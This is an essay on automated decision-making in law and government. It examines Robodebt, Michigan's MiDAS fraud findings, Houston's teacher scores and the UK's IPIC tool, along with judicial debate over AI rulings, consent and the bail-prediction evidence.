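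The principle should be strictest where a person could go to prison or get a criminal record, and the state should have to show that its software is fit for the purpose. Minor fines can follow from simple rules that people have approved in advance, as long as somebody will listen to objections. Some civil losses deserve as much care as a prison sentence, but the case for making the state prove that its software works is strongest in criminal trials, because only there must the state prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

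## How does it apply to debts, benefits and jobs decided by public authorities?

Ruth Amsel is invented, but the Australian government used the same averaging from 2015 to 2019 to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. Authorities in Michigan and Houston also used software to take away money or jobs, and their systems failed for different reasons.

### Robodebt

Australians on benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight. The scheme that became known as Robodebt checked those reports against averages of tax office figures, which often covered a whole year.

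Suppose a fruit picker earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. He reports his income truthfully and claims benefit only when he is out of work. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
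| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on his actual pay | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged pay | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | A$500 |

The government would therefore ask him to return A$6,500 of the A$7,800 it had properly paid him. Averaging doesn't harm someone who actually earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but people who move on and off benefits rarely have such steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for a public inquiry, adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is especially inaccurate for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

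If the figures didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference, and it raised a debt only if they gave no explanation or an inadequate one. People therefore had to prove they owed nothing. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the claims went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so the fruit picker might have needed payslips from a farm he had left five years earlier.

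The flaws in this method were obvious without statistical training, and officials noticed them. A Federal Court judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), quotes the commission's account at length. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that the law was based on people's actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply with it. Policy staff warned that the debts might be wrong. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing to ministers stating that the plan would need new legislation. Within two weeks, the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It claimed that no legislation was necessary and that the government would go on assessing income as before. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed.

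Some people later appealed to a tribunal, whose members rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in numerous decisions, but the government kept using it. The commission thought it was apparent by the start of 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the scheme continued until November 2019. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people really had been overpaid, although averaging alone couldn't establish that. When the department recalculated their debts properly, they owed at least as much as it had collected from them.

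Robodebt failed because it had no legal basis and nobody had to consider whether a particular person owed the money before the government demanded it, not because people couldn't understand it. Adding a reviewer might not have helped. If her manager had assured her that averaging was lawful, she could have checked the arithmetic, approved the fruit picker's debt and sincerely believed that he owed it. A considered position has to include a judgment that the rule is lawful, and junior officials usually have to rely on others for that. The ministers and senior officials who had the legal warnings were much better placed to stop the scheme.

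The courts took years to fully establish what officials had known. When Justice Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021, he thought it should have been obvious that many claimants had irregular earnings. But *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (The New Daily, 2021) reports that he wasn't convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and that he preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

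The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants used them to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement, which provides A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Because the parties settled, he didn't have to decide whether any official had committed that wrong, but he thought the claimants' case was stronger from 2017 onward.

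Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Payments for individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a demand in 2016 could therefore wait twelve years for a payment based on their own losses.

A wrongful debt isn't always easier to undo than a wrongful jail term. The new Robodebt settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Courts and agencies shouldn't assume that a financial loss is minor.

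### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a software system called MiDAS make fraud findings without human backup, according to Government Technology. A state review later examined 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and found that 93% of the automatic findings were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

About 28,000 other findings had involved people to some extent. The agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged somebody's wages over a whole quarter, a mistake much like Robodebt's. Suppose a welder earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if he earned $500 in each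 of those eight weeks and hid it.

Without the reversals that involved averaging, the agency would have overturned only about 13% of the findings it reviewed. One bad rule therefore accounts for most of the errors, and the people involved evidently didn't stop it. The fall from 93% to 47.5% doesn't prove that human involvement halved the errors, since the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

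A reversal also didn't always mean that the person was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often failed to supply one. But the agency should have had that evidence before it accused anyone.

MiDAS most clearly lacked a considered position. Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, and a mismatch between two sets of wage records can't show what the welder intended. Somebody has to ask whether he misread the form or his employer reported the wrong dates. A finding of fraud also condemns the person as a cheat and brings a penalty, so Taylor's argument about condemnation seems to apply even though no criminal court is involved.

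By August 2017 the agency had finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases. It reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Earlier that year the agency had reached an agreement in one lawsuit over the fraud findings, announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). It said it would continue to delay collecting money from people while they appealed.

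The lawyer Jennifer Lord filed another lawsuit in 2015, which went through the state courts. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* describes a hearing at which a lawyer for the state disclosed that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims from the previous six years. Lord worried that some of those people might have no remedy. Human staff would need a very long time to re-examine years of old claims, but software can do it quickly, so people can be accused over benefits they stopped receiving long ago.

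### Houston's teachers

From 2011, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with software that neither the district nor the teachers could check. The program, owned by a private company, SAS, compared the growth in a teacher's pupils' test scores with the Texas average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, so a teacher with −2.01 got a worse rating than one with −1.99, although a gap that small is statistically meaningless.

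In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it assessed principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith wrote that SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and wouldn't show them even to the school district. The district didn't check the scores or pay anyone else to. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, though he had far more access to the code than any teacher would have had.

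The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. To correct one, it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score. Smith pointed out that a teacher therefore couldn't be sure of her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over urine tests that showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed, so the men couldn't have them tested independently, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. He thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because laboratories know how to detect cocaine, whereas experts disagree about how to measure good teaching. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district couldn't dismiss people based on scores that nobody could check.

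This is more than Wisconsin's Supreme Court required for Eric Loomis the year before, when it was satisfied that he could check the facts used to calculate his score. Houston's school district argued, as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor. Smith found it hard to believe that a hearing officer would feel free to ignore the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

However, his ruling was only about whether teachers could check that the program had calculated their scores correctly. They lost on whether the scores were a good measure of teaching, because the US Constitution allows a government to use a crude method as long as it is rational. On this reasoning, a district could publish every line of the code and then dismiss an excellent teacher because of a crude score. The ruling supports a right to understand the decision, but it doesn't require anyone to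 consider and decide whether she is a bad teacher.

The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to align their own ratings of classroom teaching with the scores. The district denied this, and Smith found that the facts were in dispute. If the allegation was true, a principal who had watched a good lesson might have had to rate it badly because the program had given the teacher a low score. Her rating would then have looked like independent support for that score.

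Smith allowed the due process claim to proceed, but the case never reached a final judgment. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled that October, paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using the program. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the use of such scores to dismiss teachers in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

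### Officials who approve recommendations

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies written rules to people's records and suggests what an official should consider doing next. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation. Eastern Eye (2024) reported a relevant caseload of about 41,000 people.

In the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that staff accept or reject each IPIC recommendation and have no targets for either. It says that accepting one doesn't trigger any action, because staff must still enter the action in another system. It also denies using IPIC to decide on bail, bail conditions or removal directions.

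The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and "returns", meaning deportations. The group also found that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

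The regulator read the unredacted documents and accepted the Home Office's description of the tool. But the regulator was deciding whether the Home Office could keep information secret, and didn't investigate how carefully officials review the recommendations. The two accounts of what IPIC does may differ less than they seem to. For example, a recommendation to review a man's bail conditions doesn't tell the official what the conditions should be.

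It is more worrying that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Suppose an official gets 100 recommendations in a day, 20 of which are unsuitable, and needs three minutes to explain each rejection. Explaining all 20 would take her an hour, which she could save by accepting everything. Explanations are useful because they can help developers correct the rules, but the Home Office could ask for a brief reason for either decision, which would remove much of the incentive to accept.

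An official also depends on accurate records. ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes a different Home Office system, which holds information for border checks. The department launched it without a proper way for staff to report mistakes. After the department introduced one, staff reported more than 6,500 incidents and the department removed around 5,000 incorrect records. If IPIC's records contain similar mistakes, an official could consider a recommendation carefully and still approve action against the wrong person.

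Migrants are less able to notice such mistakes because, according to Privacy International, nobody tells them about the tool. The Home Office argues that people could use details of the rules to make their cases a low priority. That is a fair reason to withhold the exact rules, but a weaker reason not to tell someone afterwards that software picked out their case and which facts about them it used.

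In August 2025, Privacy International (2025) complained to the regulator that IPIC and a second tool, used in reviewing electronic monitoring, appeared to lack adequate human review. The Open Rights Group, another campaign group, criticised IPIC and similar systems in 2026. The Home Office replied that AI doesn't replace human decisions, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. The matter remains unsettled, and the Home Office could provide much better evidence by publishing how often staff reject recommendations and how many deliberately planted mistakes they catch in tests.

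### What changes when one rule covers everyone

Robodebt claimed money from an average of about 270 people a day, including weekends. A careless official who sent ten wrongful demands every working day would need nearly 190 years to reach as many people as the whole scheme did, and someone would probably notice the errors well before then.

A right to complain afterwards doesn't solve this problem. Michigan's completed review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and the agency reversed about 44,000 of those cases. The UK's 2025 Act relies on people to contest most automated decisions themselves, so many wrong decisions will stand if people there don't appeal either.

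Having someone examine every file, which agencies may say they can't afford, would probably have cost Australia much less than its two settlements. If an official had spent two hours on each of the 433,000 cases, at A$100 an hour, the total would have been about A$87 million. The settlements come to about A$660 million, not counting the money the government had to refund.

Testing the rule first, as Ben Green's proposal would require, would have been far cheaper. If 47.5% of a system's findings are wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen files contain no mistake is about 1 in 630. Checking ten files would therefore almost certainly have revealed a mistake, provided the person checking looked at actual weekly or fortnightly pay instead of repeating the averaging.

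Scale can also make mistakes easier to correct. Once an agency knows that a rule is wrong, it can search for every case the rule affected, whereas the mistakes of a thousand clerks may have nothing in common to search for.

But testing a sample works best for common mistakes. If a rule is wrong for only 1% of people, a sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of including none of their cases. In a scheme the size of Robodebt, 1% would be more than 4,000 people, and the agency might not find out about them unless somebody considered their cases individually.

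## May a machine decide a civil case, and does consent matter?

Suppose Ruth Amsel appeals against her £2,990 debt, and the tribunal is also a program. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), thinks this would be a bigger step than letting the agency use software. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a lecture to Scottish judges, he accepts that a government may use AI to work out somebody's pension. But a final court ruling is that person's last chance to challenge the result, so he would not let a machine make it unless the person agreed.

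Civil courts also settle disputes between private parties. Suppose the hotel where Amsel works refuses to pay her £1,800 for overtime, and she sues. Either side can lose a right if the court decides wrongly. The court could deny Amsel pay she is legally owed, or make the hotel pay money it doesn't owe. A long delay would also harm Amsel, even if she wins.

### The disagreement among senior judges

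Vos thinks machines will inevitably act as judges in some fields. In a later lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicts that litigants will trust machine rulings once these prove at least as reliable as human ones. Many people would then prefer an answer in minutes, at little or no cost, to waiting months or years for a judge. He expects the change to start with the tasks closest to arithmetic, such as calculating damages for an injury or valuing a minority shareholder's stake. A group of French academics has also recommended considering algorithms for injury compensation. France's ban on basing judgments on personality profiles might not prevent this, since setting compensation for a broken leg doesn't usually require a court to assess anyone's conduct.

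Vos cites eBay as evidence that people already accept machine decisions. eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human intervention. This is weak evidence about courts, because most of these disputes presumably concern small purchases, and a buyer who loses can usually still sue the seller.

Vos sets two conditions for machine rulings. The parties must give fully informed consent, "with their eyes open", and the legislature must first change the law after a careful debate. He regards the right to a human ruling as deeply entrenched in the constitution, so courts could not abandon it on their own. He adds that a machine can reach a conclusion in seconds, but the people affected may need days or months to understand and accept it, usually with another person's help. He expects high levels of dissatisfaction if courts don't introduce machine rulings carefully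 and by consent.

Lord Sales, now deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, took up the same question in a speech in November 2026. The legal journalist Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that he called low-value civil disputes an "obvious possible field of experimentation". He suggested that AI might make the first decision in planning, regulatory or welfare cases, which a human court could review. He thought serious criminal cases were plainly very different.

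Part of his reason is that AI already helps people write and file claims, and he expects a flood of them. According to the Bulgarian news report *AI искове, AI съдия*, he wondered whether the courts would need AI themselves to cope. The report also describes his warning that as AI becomes more reliable, people will accept its answers more readily, until the person who is supposed to check them simply approves them. Research on automation bias supports his concern.

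The judiciary's position statement sounds much stricter. Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI and Vos's successor, issued it in October 2026. Legal Cheek quotes its rule that "AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access disabled.

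The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because the statement tells judges what they may do with software now, while Vos and Sales ask what the law might allow later. Lord Briggs, another Supreme Court justice, considers what courts use AI for to be ultimately a democratic question and not one for judges, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. He too thinks AI might suit small disputes, such as low-value online consumer claims. The High Court judge Joanna Smith told a conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI to decide simple traffic or parking cases, as Janes (2026) reports in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*.

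Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports the retired Supreme Court justice's objection that AI can't empathise with people. Even a parking dispute can call for empathy. A driver who stopped on a yellow line because her child was choking needs somebody to see why the rule shouldn't apply to her. This is a good argument for letting her reach a person, but a weaker one for having a judge decide every parking case, since most drivers have no such excuse.

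### Whether a program can be a tribunal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair hearing within a reasonable time by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that others disagree. In his two lectures he states this doubt more than he argues for it, so this section considers each requirement separately.

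"Established by law" is the easiest requirement to meet, because a parliament could pass a statute making the program a court. Impartiality is partly testable. Researchers could submit the same claim a thousand times under different names and see whether the result changed, but they would find only the biases they thought to test for.

Independence is much harder to achieve. A judge with a secure job can rule against the government that pays her, whereas whoever controls a program can change how it rules. In Amsel's appeal, the state would both demand the money and supply the judge. Somebody at the ministry could make the program slightly stricter with benefit claimants, and nobody in the courtroom would notice. Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England, described a subtler danger in a lecture quoted in Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence*. She warned that if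 courts buy, fund and assess AI mainly for efficiency, "the constitutional function of the judiciary will be subordinated to managerial objectives". Judges could reduce this danger by controlling the program themselves, publishing it and recording every change. But the program's independence would then depend on judges, so it would hardly be a reason to do without them.

Article 6 doesn't say that a tribunal must be human, though its drafters in 1950 can hardly have imagined any other kind. Similar doubts arise outside Europe. Vos points out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights uses much the same words as Article 6 but also requires a tribunal to be "competent". He also finds it hard to imagine a machine as the jury that Australia's constitution requires for serious federal crimes.

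Sales argues that the machine doesn't have to be a tribunal if a human court supervises it. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights already accepts decisions by specialist officials when judges supervise them properly. Whether this would help Amsel depends on what the supervising court can do. She gets a considered human judgment if a judge hears her case afresh, but if the judge may only correct errors of law, the machine's mistaken finding that she earned money in January might stand.

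She also has to ask for the review, and the Michigan fraud cases showed that many people who suffer a mistake never complain. Sales's model might comply with Article 6 in every case because everyone *could* go to a human court, but it would satisfy the strong reading only for those who did.

### Deciding a case and helping to decide it

The position statement's ban on AI determining outcomes works only if we can tell when AI has determined one. Vos says he finds this the most difficult problem in the area. The software that lawyers buy for legal research can also answer the question that decides the case, far faster than a judge can check the answer. He imagines a judge with 1,000 decisions to approve and predicts that pressure of time and money would lead her to accept the machine's recommendations. In a 40-hour week, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each. She couldn't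 verify anything properly in that time, but her signed judgments might look the same as if she had.

Limiting AI to routine tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. The English judiciary has run pilots in which AI summarises documents and builds chronologies. Suppose Amsel's file against the hotel is 300 pages long, and the summary leaves out the email in which her manager approved the overtime. A judge who reads only the summary may reject the claim after careful thought, but the software's omission will have decided the case. One English tax judge avoided this by treating AI summaries as a first draft and satisfying himself that they were accurate.

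ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that the South African judge Ingrid Opperman contrasts software that helps a judge with software that decides the matter or serves as the "verifier of last instance". Verification matters here because a busy judge may be tempted to let one program check another. In a different South African case, decided in January 2025, lawyers had cited nine earlier cases, only two of which existed. When the judge asked ChatGPT about them, it confirmed one that the court couldn't find. Newer models may do better, but a program is still a poor checker if it makes the same kind of mistake as the original author.

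It may be more useful to ask whether the judge reached a conclusion before seeing the machine's. Birss, for example, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, and said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable version of it. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he now finishes a judgment before uploading it to the judiciary's chatbot to check for inconsistencies. A judge who works this way still has to read the file and think, so she saves little of the time that courts with long queues most want to save.

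Sales also worries that future judges may not be able to check a machine. Lawyers develop judgment by reading dozens of cases, making bad points and having someone explain why they are bad. If software does that work, he argues, courts could end up requiring human checks while removing the training that makes people capable of them. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) quotes him as saying the greater danger is that people "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong".

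He proposes training some lawyers and judges partly without AI, and perhaps investing more in a smaller group of experts. This should help with skill but could worsen the shortage of time, because fewer people would be checking more rulings.

### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let someone other than a court make a binding decision. Vos describes an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association and its international division announced in December 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, up to a limit that he gives as either $25,000 or $50,000. The AI assesses the merits of the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator then reviews the reasoning and the decision.

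This could satisfy the strong reading, depending on how the human reviews the draft. Suppose an arbitrator charges $400 an hour and would normally spend three hours reading the file and two writing the award. Deciding a $20,000 dispute then costs $2,000. If she spends one hour checking the AI's draft instead, the parties save $1,600. If she first reads the whole file and makes up her own mind, they save at most the two hours of writing, or $800. So at least half of the $1,600 is saved because no human reads the whole file.

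Construction disputes decided on documents alone are a sensible place to start, since nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. But the human reviewer has the same papers as the machine, so she can't supply facts it lacked, which is where human review is most useful. She can only notice what the draft overlooked or got wrong, and an hour may not be enough for that.

Vos sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties shouldn't agree to machine arbitration. But the winner may still need a court to make the loser pay. Under the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing arbitration awards abroad, a court may refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. The loser might argue that an award no human had properly considered conflicts with that policy. Vos thinks such challenges may make machine arbitration less attractive.

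### What consent can replace

People may give up money claims without anybody judging that they should. Amsel could drop her claim, settle it for £900, or agree with the hotel to toss a coin. Nobody would endorse the result of the toss, but if she lost, she could hardly complain that nobody had considered her case. The same seems true if both sides knowingly agree to let a program decide.

Amsel accepts a method before she knows how it will rule, so her consent isn't a considered position on the result, which she may think absurd. But her consent makes such a position less necessary, because she can lose only what she chose to put at risk. The strong reading, as stated, has no exception for consent, and it probably needs one. Without it, she could gamble her £1,800 on a coin toss but couldn't let a program that reads her emails decide who gets the money.

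Most of the arguments for the principle leave room for an exception when a person consents. If she freely chose the procedure, it is hard to argue that she couldn't reasonably endorse it, or that respect for her requires overruling her choice. Somebody who thinks a ruling must rest on legal reasons can treat the result as a kind of settlement. Existing law also allows for consent. Sales says that properly informed and voluntary waiver has a "recognised place" in the case law on Article 6, and the GDPR has an exception for explicit consent.

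Amsel can consent to give up only what is hers. Two parents can't agree to let a program decide where their child will live, because the child has an interest in the result and hasn't consented. Other workers also have an interest in what courts decide. If every overtime dispute goes to a machine, a judge may never settle whether an hour spent waiting for a delivery counts as work. Vos thinks humans will remain crucial to developing legal principles, but they can't do that without cases.

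Requiring both sides to consent also gives each a veto, which may suit whichever side gains from delay. The hotel still has Amsel's £1,800. If she would accept a machine ruling tomorrow and a judge will take two years, the hotel has an obvious reason to insist on a judge. A legislature could deal with this by letting the machine make a provisional ruling that takes effect unless either side asks for a judge. It could also require whoever asks to pay the disputed sum into court in the meantime, perhaps with an exception for people who can't afford to. The hotel could then have a judge decide the case but couldn't keep the money while it waited. However, Amsel would lose the protection that Vos wants if she didn't know she could object.

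### What the parties need to know

Amsel might give informed consent to an opaque program without being able to follow its reasoning, just as she could make an informed bet on a coin toss without understanding how the coin works, as long as she knew the odds were even. She would need to know how often the program goes wrong in cases like hers, whether it favours employers, who built and paid for it, and whether she could appeal to a person.

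Nobody can yet tell Amsel this about most systems. Vos notes that most countries have neither created the dedicated models that machine rulings would need nor tested them for reliability and bias. She cannot give fully informed consent to an untested system. Testing is also harder for rulings than for debts. There is no record of who should have won a disputed overtime claim, so testers would probably have to compare the program's rulings with those of several experienced judges working separately. Amsel should also know where those judges disagreed.

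She should also know how the program behaves when someone argues with it. Vos reports that Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, worries about chatbots that give confident answers and then change or withdraw them when challenged, and about their tendency to flatter users. A program with these faults might favour whichever party wrote last or pressed hardest, and the parties would not learn this from its overall accuracy.

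The hotel may learn these things before Amsel does. Suppose it belongs to a chain that has 400 such disputes a year. By the second year, its lawyers may have noticed that the program undervalues overtime claims but is generous to workers who were unfairly dismissed. They could agree to the machine in overtime cases and insist on a judge in dismissal cases. Each worker would have consented, but workers as a group would do worse than if all the cases had gone to the machine or all had gone to a judge. Publishing results by type of claim would help, as would making large companies choose one route in advance for all their cases.

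The timing of consent also matters. If Amsel agreed to machine rulings in paragraph 14 of a contract she signed on her first day at work, she had no dispute to think about and probably no real choice. Her agreement would mean much more if she gave it after the dispute arose, had seen the error rates, and had a few days to change her mind.

### Consent and the queue

Vos expects courts to use machines only with the parties' agreement at first, but thinks acceptance "will rapidly become automatic" because machines are much faster and cheaper. He presents this as a prediction, but it makes his safeguard, consent, look weak. If nearly everyone agrees because they can't wait, consent may no longer protect anybody.

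Suppose Amsel has good information about a program that would give her a 70% chance of winning, while a judge would give her 80%. Ignoring costs, her £1,800 claim is worth £1,260 on average with the program and £1,440 with the judge. If either could decide her case next month, she would choose the judge. But she would have to wait two years for the judge and has rent to pay in winter, so she chooses the program.

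Amsel's choice is rational, and she may be glad to have it. Many people have no practical way to get a decision from a judge, even a slow one. Briggs (2026) recalls that his 2016 review of the civil courts found very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much and the loser may have to pay the other side's legal bill. Forbidding Amsel to use the machine because her choice isn't perfectly free would leave her waiting for a judge, which is worse for her.

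On the other hand, the state has a duty under Article 6 to give her a hearing within a reasonable time. If it breaks that duty and then offers her a machine, it benefits from its own failure. She may accept the machine, but the state can't claim that she preferred it to the hearing she was owed. If most claimants choose the machine, the government may also hire fewer judges, which would lengthen the queue and leave later claimants with even less of a choice.

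Courts could use AI to shorten the queue of cases without letting it decide any of them. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told peers in 2026 that many judges find submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest when AI has helped to write them, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). But AI also makes claims easier to bring, so courts might not save time overall.

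A government could test how freely people consent by offering the same program in courts with short and long queues and comparing how many people choose it. If 80% choose it where a judge takes two years and 20% where a judge takes six weeks, most of those who choose it in the slow courts are probably trying to avoid the wait.

So consent can justify machine rulings in small disputes about money, if both sides know the odds, a judge is available within a reasonable time, and the loser can have a person rehear the case. It is much less convincing in an eviction, because a tenant who chose badly under pressure may lose her home before anyone reconsiders her case. It is also weak in a case like Amsel's appeal against her debt, even though welfare is one of the fields Sales suggests. In her case, the state claims the money, provides the program and controls how long she would wait for a judge.

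## Would the principle still hold if machines decided better than people?

Ruth Amsel had a better chance with the judge than with the program. If the program got more cases right, the principle would still require a human decision, and people like her would suffer from the extra mistakes. So if machines become good enough, the principle may mostly harm the people it is meant to protect.

### The bail study

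The best-known evidence that machines could decide better than people comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' decisions with those of a machine-learned model that predicted what defendants would do if released. No one could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied partly on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which gave lenient and strict judges a similar mix of defendants.

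Suppose two judges hear 1,000 cases each. The lenient judge releases 900 people and the strict one releases 800. Court records show how all 900 behaved, so we can have the model pick 100 of them to jail and then count the crimes committed by the other 800. If those 800 committed fewer crimes than the 800 the strict judge released, the model chose better than she did while jailing the same number of people.

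In one simulation, using the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, repeated in a later paper that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

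The 41.9% figure is harder to reconcile with the principle. If judges jail 1,000 people before trial, the model might send 419 of them home with no increase in crime. Tom Garrick could easily be one of them. Anyone who insists that a judge decide has to justify keeping those 419 people in jail.

There are reasons to discount these figures. They are upper estimates from a simulation, and real judges often override a model. The comparison of lenient and strict judges also can't show directly what would happen if a court freed people whom every judge would have jailed. As with the Virginia sentencing estimate, the judges may have had reasons that the records don't show. Results also vary between places and tools, and the Dane County judge seems to have been right to override some recommendations.

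But a defender of the principle shouldn't rely on these doubts, because an objection based only on a model's inaccuracy fails once somebody builds one that is accurate enough.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. People choose every machine's data and goals, so he thinks the right can only mean that a person judges the case after the machine has classified somebody. He focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as those about bail and welfare, and rejects four possible grounds for the right.

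He argues that accuracy tends to favour the machine. The law guarantees people a procedure that keeps mistakes acceptably rare across all cases, not a correct result in each one, which is why courts can convict without being certain. If machines make fewer mistakes than people, a concern for accuracy is no reason to prefer people.

The affected person might have other reasons to want a human to decide, such as dignity or the hope of mercy. Huq replies that a brisk hearing before a powerful stranger can be more humiliating than a decision by an impersonal machine, and that nobody has a right to mercy. A better reason is that the affected person may know something the machine doesn't. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person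 looked into it.

Huq thinks her story is misleading because it leaves out the mistakes that human review adds. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, giving judges more discretion. The differences between judges' sentences then nearly doubled in some places. In two studies, probation officers' overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

Huq argues that letting only rejected applicants appeal wouldn't solve the problem. Undeserving applicants will appeal too, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. If an official believes an undeserving applicant, that person gets money that a needier one could have had. Huq would rather improve the system for everyone than correct it one complaint at a time.

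He also rejects the idea that the state owes everybody a reasoned, individual decision. Governments often act without giving reasons, and a machine's designers build their reasons into it beforehand. Human judgment relies on generalisations too. He sees more of a problem when the state blames somebody for a past act. Suppose 90% of hotel workers in Amsel's town hide income. That statistic would count against her whether or not she was honest, so penalising people based on it would give them no reason to be honest. But he points out that governments mostly use machine learning to predict what people will do.

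His remaining concern is the effect on society. Human decisions might slow an overreaching state or help the law develop, but he doubts that scattered individuals could achieve much by exercising a right.

He therefore proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, which people could enforce in court. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He admits that these requirements need more work. He also accepts that machines shouldn't decide where there is too little data, nothing suitable to predict, or a moral judgment to make. Critics say risk scores fail this test because there is no good measure of how prone a person is to violence.

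Huq's argument is mainly about decisions like Garrick's bail and Amsel's debt, since many civil and criminal trials involve moral judgments. Huq's alternative would help Amsel, because the averaging would fail any serious test, but it might not help Garrick. A statistical model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk of missing a hearing go on to miss one. If 30% of all defendants miss a hearing, a program that gives everybody 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless. The legal standard would therefore have to require more than calibration, and Garrick couldn't check from jail whether the program met it. He would need a regulator, or a lawyer with thousands of other people's records, to check for him.

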